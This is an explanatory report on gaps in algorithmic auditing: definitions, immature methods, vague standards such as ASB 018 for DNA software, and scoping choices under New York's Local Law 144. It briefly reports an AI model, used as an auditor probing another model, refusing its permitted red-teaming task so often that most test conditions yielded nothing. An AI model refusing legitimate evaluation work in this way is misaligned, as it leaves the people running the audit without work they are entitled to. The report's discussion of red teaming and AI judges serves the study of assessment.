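# Gaps in current methods for auditing algorithmic systems, and what makes assessment hard

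## What is an algorithmic audit, and what other forms does assessment take?

An algorithmic audit assesses a named algorithmic system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated expectations in order to hold someone to account. An algorithmic system is software that scores, ranks, selects or generates, together with the data, people and procedures around it. Employers use such systems to sort job applicants, child welfare offices to estimate the risk to a child, crime laboratories to interpret mixed DNA samples, and online platforms to choose what each user sees. The general-purpose models behind chatbots are also algorithmic systems.

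The definition should include the people and procedures because software seldom makes a decision alone. The DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from the forum in which four British regulators coordinate their digital work, describes each algorithm as part of a wider "decision architecture". For example, a bank's model may score a mortgage application, and an employee may review the score before the bank decides. A regulator who wants to know whether the applicant was treated fairly has to examine both the model and the employee's review.

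### What makes an assessment an audit

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) set conditions for an algorithmic audit that other researchers have since adopted. The assessor must work separately from the team that engineered the system, though both may belong to the same company. The target must be a specific product, model or dataset, not a prototype that researchers trained to illustrate a point. The assessor must compare the target with stated expectations, which may be as loose as a list of principles or as strict as a numerical threshold. Finally, the assessment must inform a judgement that has consequences, which excludes much academic work on fairness in the abstract. Auditors can sometimes test a stand-in for the target, as when auditors of Proctorio, a product that monitors students during online exams, tested its underlying open-source software.

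Other sources define an audit differently. The 2026 MIT Press book *Auditing AI*, quoted in Diakopoulos (2026), *Auditing AI Behavior*, defines it as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that pertain to an AI system. This definition doesn't require a separate assessor or an aim of accountability. Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote the book, describes auditing more narrowly in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box*, as a way of finding out how a system works "without direct access to the internals". An engineer who reads a company's source code for a regulator would be auditing under Birhane and colleagues' definition, but not under Metaxa's.

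Part of the disagreement comes from history. Since the 1950s social scientists have run "audit studies", field experiments that compare the responses to people or applications differing in one characteristic. In the best-known example, published in 2004 and recounted by Mökander (2023) in *Auditing of AI*, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés and varied the names on them. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to bring a callback than those with Black-sounding names. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues applied the method to online platforms, where a researcher can create fake user accounts or write a program that queries a site automatically. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, credit them with first formally proposing the term "algorithm auditing".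 In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face-analysis systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of people with a wide range of skin types, and found that the systems misidentified gender most often for darker-skinned women.

Financial auditing has a separate history. The British Parliament required company directors to issue audited accounts to investors in 1844, and accountants have since built a profession on inspecting records with the client's cooperation. Mökander, drawing on the sociologist Michael Power, notes a tension between the two traditions: a professional audit aims largely to reassure, while the discrimination studies often set out to expose an injustice. So when a company announces that an auditor has examined its system, the public may assume a thorough inspection of internal records, even if the auditor only tested a single hypothesis from outside.

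*Examining the Black Box* (2020), which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wrote with the charity DataKind UK, tried to clear up confusion over terms. It argued that people were using "algorithm audit" and "algorithmic impact assessment" for four different approaches.

| Approach | What the assessor does | When | Who usually does it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Tests one hypothesis about bias by comparing inputs with outputs | After deployment | Researchers, journalists, data scientists | Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face analysis |
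| Regulatory inspection | Checks a whole system against laws or norms | After deployment, sometimes repeatedly | Regulators, compliance professionals | Draft auditing framework of the UK Information Commissioner's Office |
| Algorithmic risk assessment | Considers possible effects on society | Before deployment, often with later monitoring | The system's creator or the body commissioning it | Canadian government's algorithmic impact assessment |
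| Algorithmic impact evaluation | Studies effects on the people concerned | After deployment | Researchers, policymakers | Stanford study of a child welfare risk model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania |

The division is useful in practice because each approach supports a different conclusion. A bias audit that finds no difference between men and women does not show whether the system disadvantages people by race, or whether it does its job. A risk assessment can cover much more ground, but before deployment it can only anticipate the system's effects.

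### Evaluation, red teaming and assurance

Several other terms overlap with "audit". "Impact assessment" most commonly means a structured study of the effects a system may have on people, done before anyone uses it. Evaluation means measuring what a system does, for example by giving a language model a set of test questions. Evaluators often use the same techniques as auditors, but their work need not involve an independent assessor or hold anyone to account. Diakopoulos would reserve "evaluation" or "assurance" for a product team's checks on its own work. In red teaming, testers attack a system to expose harmful outputs or weaknesses.

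*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) uses "assurance" as the umbrella term for audits, impact assessments and red teaming. It follows the UK government in defining assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. It also notes that people often say "audit" when they mean any of these forms of assessment, as the DRCF did in 2022. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties organisation in Washington, likewise finds that people use all these words interchangeably. Mökander points out that without a shared meaning of "audit", outsiders can hardly verify a company's claim to have had one.

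### Who assesses, and when

Assessors differ in their relationship to the auditee, the organisation whose system they examine. In a first-party audit, the auditee examines its own system, and in a second-party audit, it hires a contractor to do so. A third-party auditor has no contract with the auditee. In 2021, for example, the Wall Street Journal set up 100 automated accounts to see what TikTok would recommend to them.

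Groves and colleagues, who give these definitions, warn that the line between second and third party blurs in practice and that people call both kinds "independent". Birhane and colleagues divide the field differently and count anyone with a contract as an internal auditor. A firm that a very large online platform hires for its yearly audit under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) therefore counts as an independent auditor under the law, a second-party auditor by the contract test, and an internal auditor in Birhane and colleagues' scheme.

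Assessments also differ in when they take place. Before deployment, assessors have to rely on tests that imitate expected use. Diakopoulos considers such tests particularly necessary for high-risk or rare situations. After deployment, assessors can examine what the system did in real use, whether once after an incident, at intervals or continuously. Outsiders mostly assess systems at this stage, because they cannot examine an unreleased system unless its developer invites them or they have a legal right to access it. Birhane and colleagues also recognise a middle period, in which a developer releases a system to a restricted group, redesigns it and releases it again.

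### What an assessment is for

Bogen argues that disputes over names distract people from the more useful question of what an assessment is supposed to achieve. She sorts the possible aims into four types. Informing means finding out a system's characteristics and risks. Evaluating means judging whether a system, safeguard or organisation's practice is adequate. Communicating means making the system and its effects understandable to the people they concern, and changing means giving organisations a reason to behave differently.

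Her example is red teaming. A developer that wants to find unforeseen harms needs a broad and varied group of testers who can freely use the system in realistic ways. To evaluate a safeguard, such as a filter that should block instructions for making a weapon, it does better with specialists who know the dangerous material. It may also need a definition of failure and a fixed protocol so that the specialists can measure how often the filter fails. Neither exercise substitutes for the other, because the specialists will tend to miss harms outside their protocol and the open-ended group cannot produce a dependable failure rate. OpenAI asked the red teamers of its 2024 model GPT-4o to do both kinds of work.

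### The stages of an audit

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) divides an audit into five stages, drawn from a longer scheme by Ojewale and colleagues: setting the scope, identifying standards, analysing performance, reaching a judgement and communicating it. The paper applies these stages to probabilistic genotyping software, which American crime laboratories use on DNA samples that may mix material from several people. An analyst gives the program a sample from the crime scene, a suspect's DNA profile and an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The program returns a likelihood ratio, a number that expresses how strongly the DNA evidence favours one account of who contributed over another. Each laboratory must test the software before using it in criminal cases. Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits and read five of the resulting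 reports.

To set the scope, the auditor picks the target and the issues to pursue. At this stage, a laboratory has to decide whether to test the program alone or as its analysts use it. Laboratories in Palm Beach and Maryland gave the program the true number of contributors, which an analyst working on a real case does not know. A New York City laboratory used its analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples.

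Identifying standards means deciding what would count as acceptable performance, ideally before any testing. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly identified people as contributors to a sample at rates up to 1.3% and missed true contributors at rates up to 16%. The laboratory concluded in its report that the software performed "as expected", without having said what rate would have been too high. In the next step, performance analysis, the auditor gathers and studies the data. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures and New York, in its later report, tested 40, but neither laboratory explained why its number was enough.

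At the judgement stage, the auditor turns results into a verdict and a consequence. For a crime laboratory, the natural consequence is a limit on the kinds of sample for which it may rely on the software. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories' own studies had established. None of the five reports that Jin and colleagues read set such a limit.

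In the last stage, communication, auditors record the audit's design, methods and results. Jin and colleagues found that the reports left out details another expert would need to check the claims in them. For companies that develop general-purpose AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes reports with a standard structure that covers the scope, the level of assurance (how much confidence the audit can support), the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations.

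Other researchers divide the process into different stages. Ojewale and colleagues list data collection as a separate stage and add advocacy, which means pressing for change once an audit has found harm. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes a "criterion audit" in which the auditor scopes the system, the auditee submits documents, and the auditor verifies them, for instance by watching staff repeat a computation. The result, pass or fail, is then published in a report. This procedure has no separate step for choosing standards because the auditor measures the system against a regulation or a similar framework.

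### A worked example from hiring

In hiring, the impact ratio often serves as both the measurement and the basis for the verdict. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that a tool selects, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. If a screening tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women to an interview, the selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. The women's impact ratio is then 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the men's is 1 because their selection rate is the highest.

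The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the United States, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, so the rule does not flag the tool. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the rule would have flagged it. Birhane and colleagues cite the rule as an example of a precise audit standard. Its appeal is that two assessors with the same counts will get the same answer. In New York City, Local Law 144 requires some employers to have their hiring tools audited for bias every year.

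### Three complaints

Critics make three main complaints about current assessments of algorithmic systems. The first is that the field is immature. The DRCF reported in 2022 that, outside closely regulated sectors such as health and aviation, auditors could enter the market without any assurance of their quality, and three years later Groves and colleagues still described the work as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The second is that the scope of an assessment is often unclear, so a reader of a favourable report cannot tell which parts of the system, which harms, which people or which period it covers. The third is that assessors do too little to involve stakeholders, especially the people affected by a system's decisions. Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and catalogued 390 audit tools. Many of the practitioners wanted affected people to take part in their audits, but only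 six of the catalogued tools were for setting standards with those people.

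## How mature are the methods and standards?

The assessment of algorithmic systems is still immature compared with established fields of auditing. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, contrast AI auditing with the auditing of finance, healthcare and software, which has established tools, metrics and expertise. In a mature field, practitioners agree on what they are examining and publish their methods, and competent auditors who examine the same system reach the same result. They also know how often their methods go wrong and can tell who is qualified. Algorithmic assessment has plenty of frameworks, but assessors don't agree on which to use, and researchers have barely begun to measure how reliable the results are.

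### Agreement on what to assess

Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, looked for documents that explain how to assess the effects of an AI system. They searched four academic databases and three web search engines, wrote to 242 organisations, and had 181 documents by September 2021. Most of these either discussed impact assessments without explaining how to do one, or described using AI in some other kind of assessment, such as an environmental one. Only 38 offered practical guidance.

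Stahl and colleagues reviewed 38 assessment methods, including short blog posts, spreadsheets of scoring criteria and peer-reviewed articles. Human rights were the most common topic. About half the methods mentioned legal duties, usually those under European data protection law. Few covered environmental effects, and only one distinguished between short-, medium- and long-term risks. Two organisations that followed different documents could therefore assess the same system in good faith and consider different harms. The methods showed some convergence but no full agreement on content, structure or implementation.

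Brecker, Lins and Sunyaev (2023), in *Why it Remains Challenging to Assess Artificial Intelligence*, screened 2,103 articles, kept 50 and described assessments as "mainly at a prototypical stage". They suggested that progress was slow because developers were waiting for regulators to say what a system must achieve. Regulators were hesitating because they were unsure what the technology could do and how far anyone could oversee it, which left assessors without a benchmark.

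Since both reviews were published, New York City has begun to enforce Local Law 144, the DSA has required audits of the largest platforms, and the EU's AI Act has come into force. These laws specify what some assessors must examine, but they haven't produced a shared view of the work as a whole. For *Going pro?*, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who assess AI systems, write standards or train assessors. Nearly all agreed that assurance should help to establish whether a system and its developer deserve trust, but their answers about what activities this involves varied so much that no coherent set emerged. People with a background in financial services wanted to reserve "audit" for work with defined standards and consequences, while others used the word because clients understand it. The sample is too small to establish how common each view is, but experienced practitioners still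 disagree about basic questions, such as what counts as an audit.

A more recent review, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), had similar findings for audits of whole AI systems rather than single components. More than 66% of the audits it covered were concepts or proposals. Over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be, and most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. The review concludes that these audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

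### Published methods and published audits

The largest survey of auditors appears in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), which catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved algorithmic audits or bore directly on them. The researchers sent the survey to contacts at every organisation, received 152 replies and interviewed 10 leading figures. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit. Among the auditors, 7% said they used a standardised framework and set of tools, and most had built their own.

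The researchers also asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results. Several of the others said confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing anything, although 82% supported some public disclosure in principle. Outsiders could therefore check very little of the field's work. The respondents came mainly from the United States, Britain and the EU, and three-quarters of them described regulation of AI audits as "not or barely present". New laws have since made that description out of date.

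Ojewale and colleagues compared the 390 tools in their inventory, completed in September 2023, with what their 35 interviewees at 24 organisations said they needed. Almost half of the tools help auditors to identify or manage standards. These include 75 statements of principle and similar documents, and 41 checklists and other self-assessments. Only two of the 390 tools are for communicating an audit's results. The interviewees still wanted frameworks that were both more standardised and better fitted to particular uses. Some found the existing ones too vague, and others thought they focused too narrowly on fairness. One auditor asked "What are we auditing for?", worried by how readily lawmakers were adopting the language of audits.

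Published audits are especially scarce in poorer regions. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, searched for second- or third-party audits and assessments of systems used in Africa, South or Southeast Asia, Latin America or the Caribbean. They found fewer than twenty published in ten years, or roughly ten to fifteen under the strictest definition. They found no fully published audits in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Yet researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

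This count needs some care because it comes from Eticas, which carries out audits, did a large share of the work counted, and stands to gain if development funders follow the paper's advice to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. The total also depends heavily on what counts as a case. A Chilean university laboratory has published summaries of more than a dozen assessments, and counting each separately would push the total past twenty. The count also misses finished work that clients keep private, including two of Eticas's own audits in Latin America, of a child welfare model and a job-matching system. Eticas contrasts its figure with the 524 firms that a 2024 government study found selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom, but this compares published reports with firms, and British firms may keep much of their work private too. Even so, the count is good evidence that people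 in these regions can read very little about the systems that affect them. Eticas also reports finding room for improvement in every system it examined.

### Would two auditors reach the same result?

Giving several qualified auditors the same system and the same access, then comparing their verdicts, would directly test how consistent audits are. There is little evidence of this kind. The nearest example comes from computer security, in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026). Two assessors separately scored the strength of security controls in two frozen snapshots from 0 to 3, producing 30 pairs of scores. They agreed exactly on 18 pairs (60%), differed by one level on 11, and differed by more than one level on the remaining pair.

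Some of that agreement would have arisen by chance, so the framework's developers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. The assessors' weighted kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights, which penalize small differences less. The developers call this moderate to substantial agreement.

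The assessors tended to disagree when the documentation described a safeguard, such as a scan for known vulnerabilities, but nothing in the snapshot enforced it automatically. One assessor could give credit for the stated intention while the other wanted proof of enforcement. The developers settled ambiguous cases by taking the lower score.

These conditions favoured agreement because both assessors worked from the same rubric, list of acceptable evidence and fixed material. In an ordinary audit, auditors also choose what to examine and how to measure it, and two auditors may choose differently. Thirty pairs of scores from two people can't show how much more disagreement this would cause.

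Some developers now use one AI model as an auditor to probe another, and further models as judges to score the resulting conversations. What the auditor elicits can depend on the context it is given, as *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found. Two of the study's model pairings used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as the auditor to test whether a model would comply with harmful requests. The auditor refused so often that only the condition with a real codebase produced any conversations to score.

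Adding more AI judges may help less than expected. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a study of nine AI judges from seven model families whose verdicts amounted to roughly two independent votes. If judges tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### How often are the methods wrong?

Assessors can miss real faults or report false ones. To measure how often each happens, researchers would need to test assessors on systems with known faults. Most tools have not been tested nearly this rigorously. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review in which about two-thirds of responsible AI tools came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

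Kim and colleagues built a toolkit and took first steps towards testing it. A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage of a system's life, and an interview protocol provides questions for each of those people. The assessor then fills in a maturity matrix, which grades every aspect of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the process and once for the outcome. For example, a team that never considered how people currently do the task gets the lowest process grade for that aspect. The outcome gets the lowest grade if the current way of working is better than the AI system in all relevant respects. The assessor uses a report template to turn the grades into one of four overall verdicts, including that they had too little access to judge.

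The researchers tried the toolkit on two systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already retired it, and the researchers interviewed four employees there. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing, and they interviewed seven people there. The interviews did expose problems. The firm had built its tool partly because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and one interviewee described "building something that no one was asking for".

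However, Kim and colleagues were applying their own toolkit, and they did not collect the data, performance records or documentation needed to judge outcomes, so the half of the matrix that grades outcomes remains largely untested. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the toolkit. Most thought it was sound, but three warned of possible errors, including inconsistent judgements between assessors. The researchers call their evidence exploratory. They write that a proper test of effectiveness would be a long-running randomised study comparing organisations that use the toolkit with others, which they leave for later.

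It is also hard to say who is qualified to do this work. People interviewed by Groves and colleagues said it requires technical skill, knowledge of law and policy, and experience of risk management, but doubted that any one person would have deep expertise in all of these. They generally preferred teams of specialists. Several bodies now train and certify auditors, but the interviewees disagreed about who should do so. Qualifications may also become outdated quickly. One practitioner estimated that the methods for evaluating autonomous AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

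### What an ISO certificate covers

A formal standard could address several of these weaknesses by specifying what every assessor should check and how. Kim and colleagues cite research that found practitioners were converging on the EU's AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), though both remain broad. The best-known certifiable standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation governs its AI.

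Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that certification under ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's governance processes and documentation, but not the behaviour of any deployed system. A certified company could follow a documented procedure for assessing risk and still sell a hiring tool that rejects qualified women far more often than qualified men.

The argument for certifying processes is that well-run organisations should build better systems. Most people in the field accept this premise, including Kim and colleagues, who add that confirming it would take long studies across many domains. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed were more doubtful about ISO/IEC 42001 itself, because many of its criteria require only that a process exists. One auditor said that a company could satisfy some of them with very little work or an enormous amount. Others thought the standard so general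 that two assurance providers in the same industry might interpret it differently.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the bodies that issue the certificates. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, it includes requirements for their impartiality. This should make it harder for a certifier to favour a paying client. The standard does not widen what the certificate covers, so an impartial certifier still examines the management system and not the hiring tool.

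### ASB 018 and the DNA software

Forensic science provides a detailed case of what happens when a standard permits minimal effort. The probabilistic genotyping software described earlier compares two explanations of a DNA sample. For a sample that appears to come from three people, an analyst might ask it to calculate:

LR = P(DNA data | the suspect and two unknown people contributed) / P(DNA data | three unknown people contributed)

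A likelihood ratio (LR) of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if the suspect did not. A high ratio for someone who did not contribute is a false positive, and a low ratio for someone who did is a false negative. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that 91 American laboratories used it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

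In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report that listed many shortcomings in forensic science and called for standards. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences created a standards board in 2015, and in 2020 the board published ASB 018, a standard for testing this kind of software. The board's factsheet explains that the tests are meant to find the range of DNA samples for which a laboratory can rely on the program.

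Jin and colleagues asked whether tests that comply with ASB 018 achieve that purpose. In a public repository, they found five reports on STRmix, dating from 2016 to 2024 and running to more than 280 pages. They listed every action that a laboratory "shall" take under the standard, gave ambiguous wording its most permissive reading, and looked in each report for a passage that could satisfy each requirement. All five reports could count as compliant. They then worked out the standard's aims from its text and factsheet, compared the laboratories' practices with those aims at each of the five audit stages, and went back to the standard to find the wording that had allowed the gaps.

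| Stage | Aim of ASB 018 | What the laboratories did | Wording that allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with the analyst's choices | Some gave the software the true number of contributors | The "system" is "software, or software and hardware" |
| Identifying standards | Define acceptable performance in advance | Called results "high" or "expected" without a threshold | Studies must "address" accuracy and other measures |
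| Performance analysis | Run enough tests on realistic samples | Did not justify sample sizes; measured accuracy only on one-person samples | Laboratories must perform "sufficient" studies |
| Judgement | Restrict use where the software fails | Called errors "not unexpected" and restricted no type of sample | "Limitations" has no definition |
| Communication | Let outsiders check the work | Left out details of samples and results | Keeping results for outsiders to examine is "incumbent upon" laboratories, not something they "shall" do |

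Much of the problem comes from the vague verbs "address" and "consider". ASB 018 requires laboratories to "consider" the effect of overestimating or underestimating the number of contributors. A laboratory can do this by entering a wrong number and noting whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down. It does not have to measure how often an analyst's wrong estimate would implicate an innocent person. Because the standard lists user inputs and error measurement as separate requirements, a laboratory can meet both without measuring how user inputs affect error rates.

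Undefined terms had a similar effect. The standard defines validation partly in terms of "predetermined specifications" but never requires a laboratory to write any down. All five reports stated that the software should "resolve" the DNA profiles of true contributors, but none explained whether a ratio just above 1 was enough or whether it had to reach, say, 1,000. One New York report called its false positives "not a failure of STRmix". After several false negatives, Colorado's report advised analysts to "exhibit caution". The factsheet explains that limitations are boundaries on the software's use, but nobody checks whether laboratories comply with it.

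The standard also does not specify who should do the testing. According to a memo in Colorado's report, ESR, the company that developed STRmix, submitted the summary and data files for the laboratory's own test. If ESR's staff also made the choices an analyst would normally make, the results may not show how the laboratory's analysts would perform.

Jin and colleagues' findings may not generalise to other reports. They estimate that about 100 such reports exist in the United States, and they read roughly one in twenty. The reports they read resemble one another partly because laboratories can use a template from STRmix's developers. Only Maryland's report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the others predate it. The researchers read the standard leniently, so a strict inspector might reject tests that they accepted. They also had to infer the standard's aims because the board had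 not set them out in full. Two of the researchers frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve this software. These limitations don't undermine the central finding, which is about what the standard's wording permits, because any reader can check it against the text.

The wording matters because courts rely on it. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, a court found that a program of this type complied with the relevant standards, including one from the forensic board, and held that this favoured admitting its results. Standards also carry legal weight under the EU's AI Act, where a high-risk system is presumed to comply with the law if its developer follows the European standards adopted under the Act.

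### Would early standards freeze poor methods?

Some practitioners would prefer that regulators not define exactly what an audit involves. In the 2022 survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 53% of respondents wanted only standards and guidelines, while 47% wanted regulation to set an exact definition. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing firm ORCAA, feared that the meaning of an audit would be "codified in various contexts and then it'll be too narrow".

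Local Law 144 gives her argument some support. It requires bias to be measured by the impact ratio, and one practitioner interviewed by Groves and colleagues objected that this ignores a tool's accuracy. An employer that chose applicants by lottery, for example, would tend to get good impact ratios. Other interviewees valued the law as a first step that made audits normal, while some worried that using a poor standard even for a short time would make assurance merely symbolic.

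ASB 018 had the opposite problem. It was so vague that it left poor methods in place, and it gave courts a reason to trust them. Three of the five reports were finished before the standard appeared, and the laboratories would have had to change almost nothing to comply. The standard advises laboratories to review their earlier tests, but none of the three added an updated report to the repository after 2020. This is weak evidence because the repository is voluntary, but it is consistent with existing practice having continued.

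A standard can be strict about some things and flexible about others, so the choice is not simply between early and late standards. Jin and colleagues would have ASB 018 require each laboratory to state, in terms that a test could prove wrong, what performance it considers acceptable and which samples it intends to analyse. The standard would not set a maximum error rate or make every laboratory test five-person mixtures. A laboratory could still set an easy target, but a defence lawyer could see and challenge it. An interviewee at a large technology company suggested a similar approach when speaking to Ojewale and colleagues, with a legal minimum that everyone must meet and more precise technical guidance and best practices on top.

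O'Neil's worry applies more strongly to standards that have to specify a measure. Experts may reasonably disagree about which definition of fairness suits a hiring tool, and a law that specifies one is hard to revise. Requiring auditors to write down their threshold before testing is much less risky, because that rule would still make sense if the preferred measure changed.

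## What should an assessment cover, and who decides?

Even with a sound method and a clear threshold, someone has to choose which parts of the system to examine, and which harms, people, uses and time period to consider. Any one of these choices can determine whether the system passes.

### How each choice can change the verdict

An assessor can examine a model, the product built around it, the whole decision process or the organisation that runs it. In the earlier hiring example, a tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which just satisfied the four-fifths rule. Suppose recruiters then interview these 90 and hire 10 of the men and 6 of the women. Over the whole process, 10% of the men and 6% of the women are hired, a ratio of 0.6, so the process fails the rule even though the tool passes it.

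A model that scores applicants has no selection rate until someone sets a cut-off score. Suppose 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score above the median. If the cut-off is the median, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 45/55 = 0.82. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 14 of them men, the ratio falls to 6/14 = 0.43. For tools that only score applicants, the rules under Local Law 144 use the median, whatever cut-off the employer applies.

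The choice of which harms to assess matters as much. An impact ratio doesn't measure a tool's accuracy, what personal data it collects, or whether a blind applicant can use it. A tool could reject everyone who relies on a screen reader and still have a perfect impact ratio between men and women.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes an example that shows how the choice of groups affects the results. In the example, a tool screens 2,571 applicants. Women have a ratio of 0.979, and the lowest ratio for any racial or ethnic group is 0.84, for Black applicants. When the auditor combines sex with race, however, Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio of 0.789, below four-fifths.

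That figure depends on 17 women, seven of whom the tool selected. If it had selected eight, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the published summary explains why and gives the group's size and selection rate. These women are 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor could leave out their ratio and publish a report on the same data in which no ratio falls below 0.8. Ratios for very small groups are erratic, but an audit that omits them can't raise a concern about those groups.

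Another question is whether an assessment should cover where and how people use the tool. An employer may rely on an audit that pools records from several employers if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women at one employer, but 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at another. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.6 at the second employer. In the pooled data, the tool selects 100 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the ratio is 0.8, and both employers can publish that figure.

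Timing can also change the result. Before an employer first uses a tool, the auditor has only test data or other employers' records, and the employer's own applicants may differ from the people in those data. New York's rule allows an employer to rely on an audit for a year. If the vendor changed the model a month after the audit, the employer could keep relying on the old version's published ratio for the next eleven months. Choosing which uses to audit, and when, is even harder for general-purpose models, because they have no fixed use and their developers update them often.

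### From open exploration to a single number

In her report for CDT, Bogen arranges assessments on a spectrum by how specific their questions are. She divides the spectrum into four bands and notes that their boundaries are loose.

| Type of inquiry | Question | Example | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | What harms might this system cause, including ones nobody has listed? | An open-ended study of an AI system's introduction into a hospital | Nobody can easily tell whether it was thorough |
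| Structured | Which of the harms on this list does the system pose? | A public red-teaming event at the DEFCON hacker conference, with 21 set categories | Harms missing from the list |
| Focused | How does the system contribute to one known problem? | Studies of unfairness in tools that estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial | No agreed method, so assessors can overlook important aspects |
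| Specific | Does the system meet a defined measure or requirement? | The impact ratio under Local Law 144 | The measure may not capture the real concern |

An assessor of a hiring tool could work anywhere on this spectrum. In an exploratory study, the assessor might begin by asking rejected applicants what happened to them. In a structured one, they might go through a list of human rights and consider how the tool affects each. To focus on age discrimination, they might examine the training data, the wording of the questions and the way recruiters treat low scores. For a specific test, they might calculate one ratio for applicants over 40.

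Broad inquiries are better at finding harms that nobody expected. The hospital study, which the system's developers carried out with social scientists, showed how much depended on nurses interpreting the system's recommendations and passing them on. An assessor who measured only the software's accuracy would have had no reason to study the nurses.

However, a broad inquiry takes a lot of time and expertise and has no obvious end. Critics complain that such studies often lack proper sampling or experimental controls. An organisation that assesses itself can spend its effort on comfortable topics, then cite the exercise as a reason to go ahead with a release. Bogen reports that practitioners without an established list of harms waste much time debating which harms to study.

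Narrow questions produce results that people can compare and act on. Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face analysis, for example, measured only error rates. Bogen notes that the researchers credit this approach with pushing three major companies to substantially reduce the disparities in those rates. A law can also tie consequences to a number, for instance by keeping a product off the market until it meets a threshold.

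The DSA shows how hard it is to enforce a broad mandate. Auditors of the largest platforms must reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must include recommendations and a timetable unless the conclusion is "positive". But the law doesn't set concrete expectations for how a platform should deal with each risk, so Bogen expects that getting platforms to make the right changes will remain difficult.

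Even so, people can disagree about how to answer a narrow question. An independent monitor and the lending company Upstart tried to establish whether a different lending model could be equally accurate and less discriminatory. They reached an impasse over the method, largely because they disagreed about how to account for statistical uncertainty. Bogen advises exploring widely while a system's harms are poorly understood, and being wary of adopting a metric too early.

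### What Local Law 144 covers

New York City chose a relatively narrow question. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to "automated employment decision tools". These are computational processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence that produce a "simplified output" such as a score, classification or recommendation. The output must also serve "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion.

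An employer must ensure that an independent auditor carries out the yearly bias audit. It must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Employment agencies have the same duties, but the companies that build the tools do not, mainly because few of those companies are based in the city.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, say that they know of no product that fully replaces human judgement in hiring. In practice, the law's reach therefore depends on the meaning of "substantially assist". Under the department's rule, a tool does so in only three situations:

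- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer considers several criteria and gives the output more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

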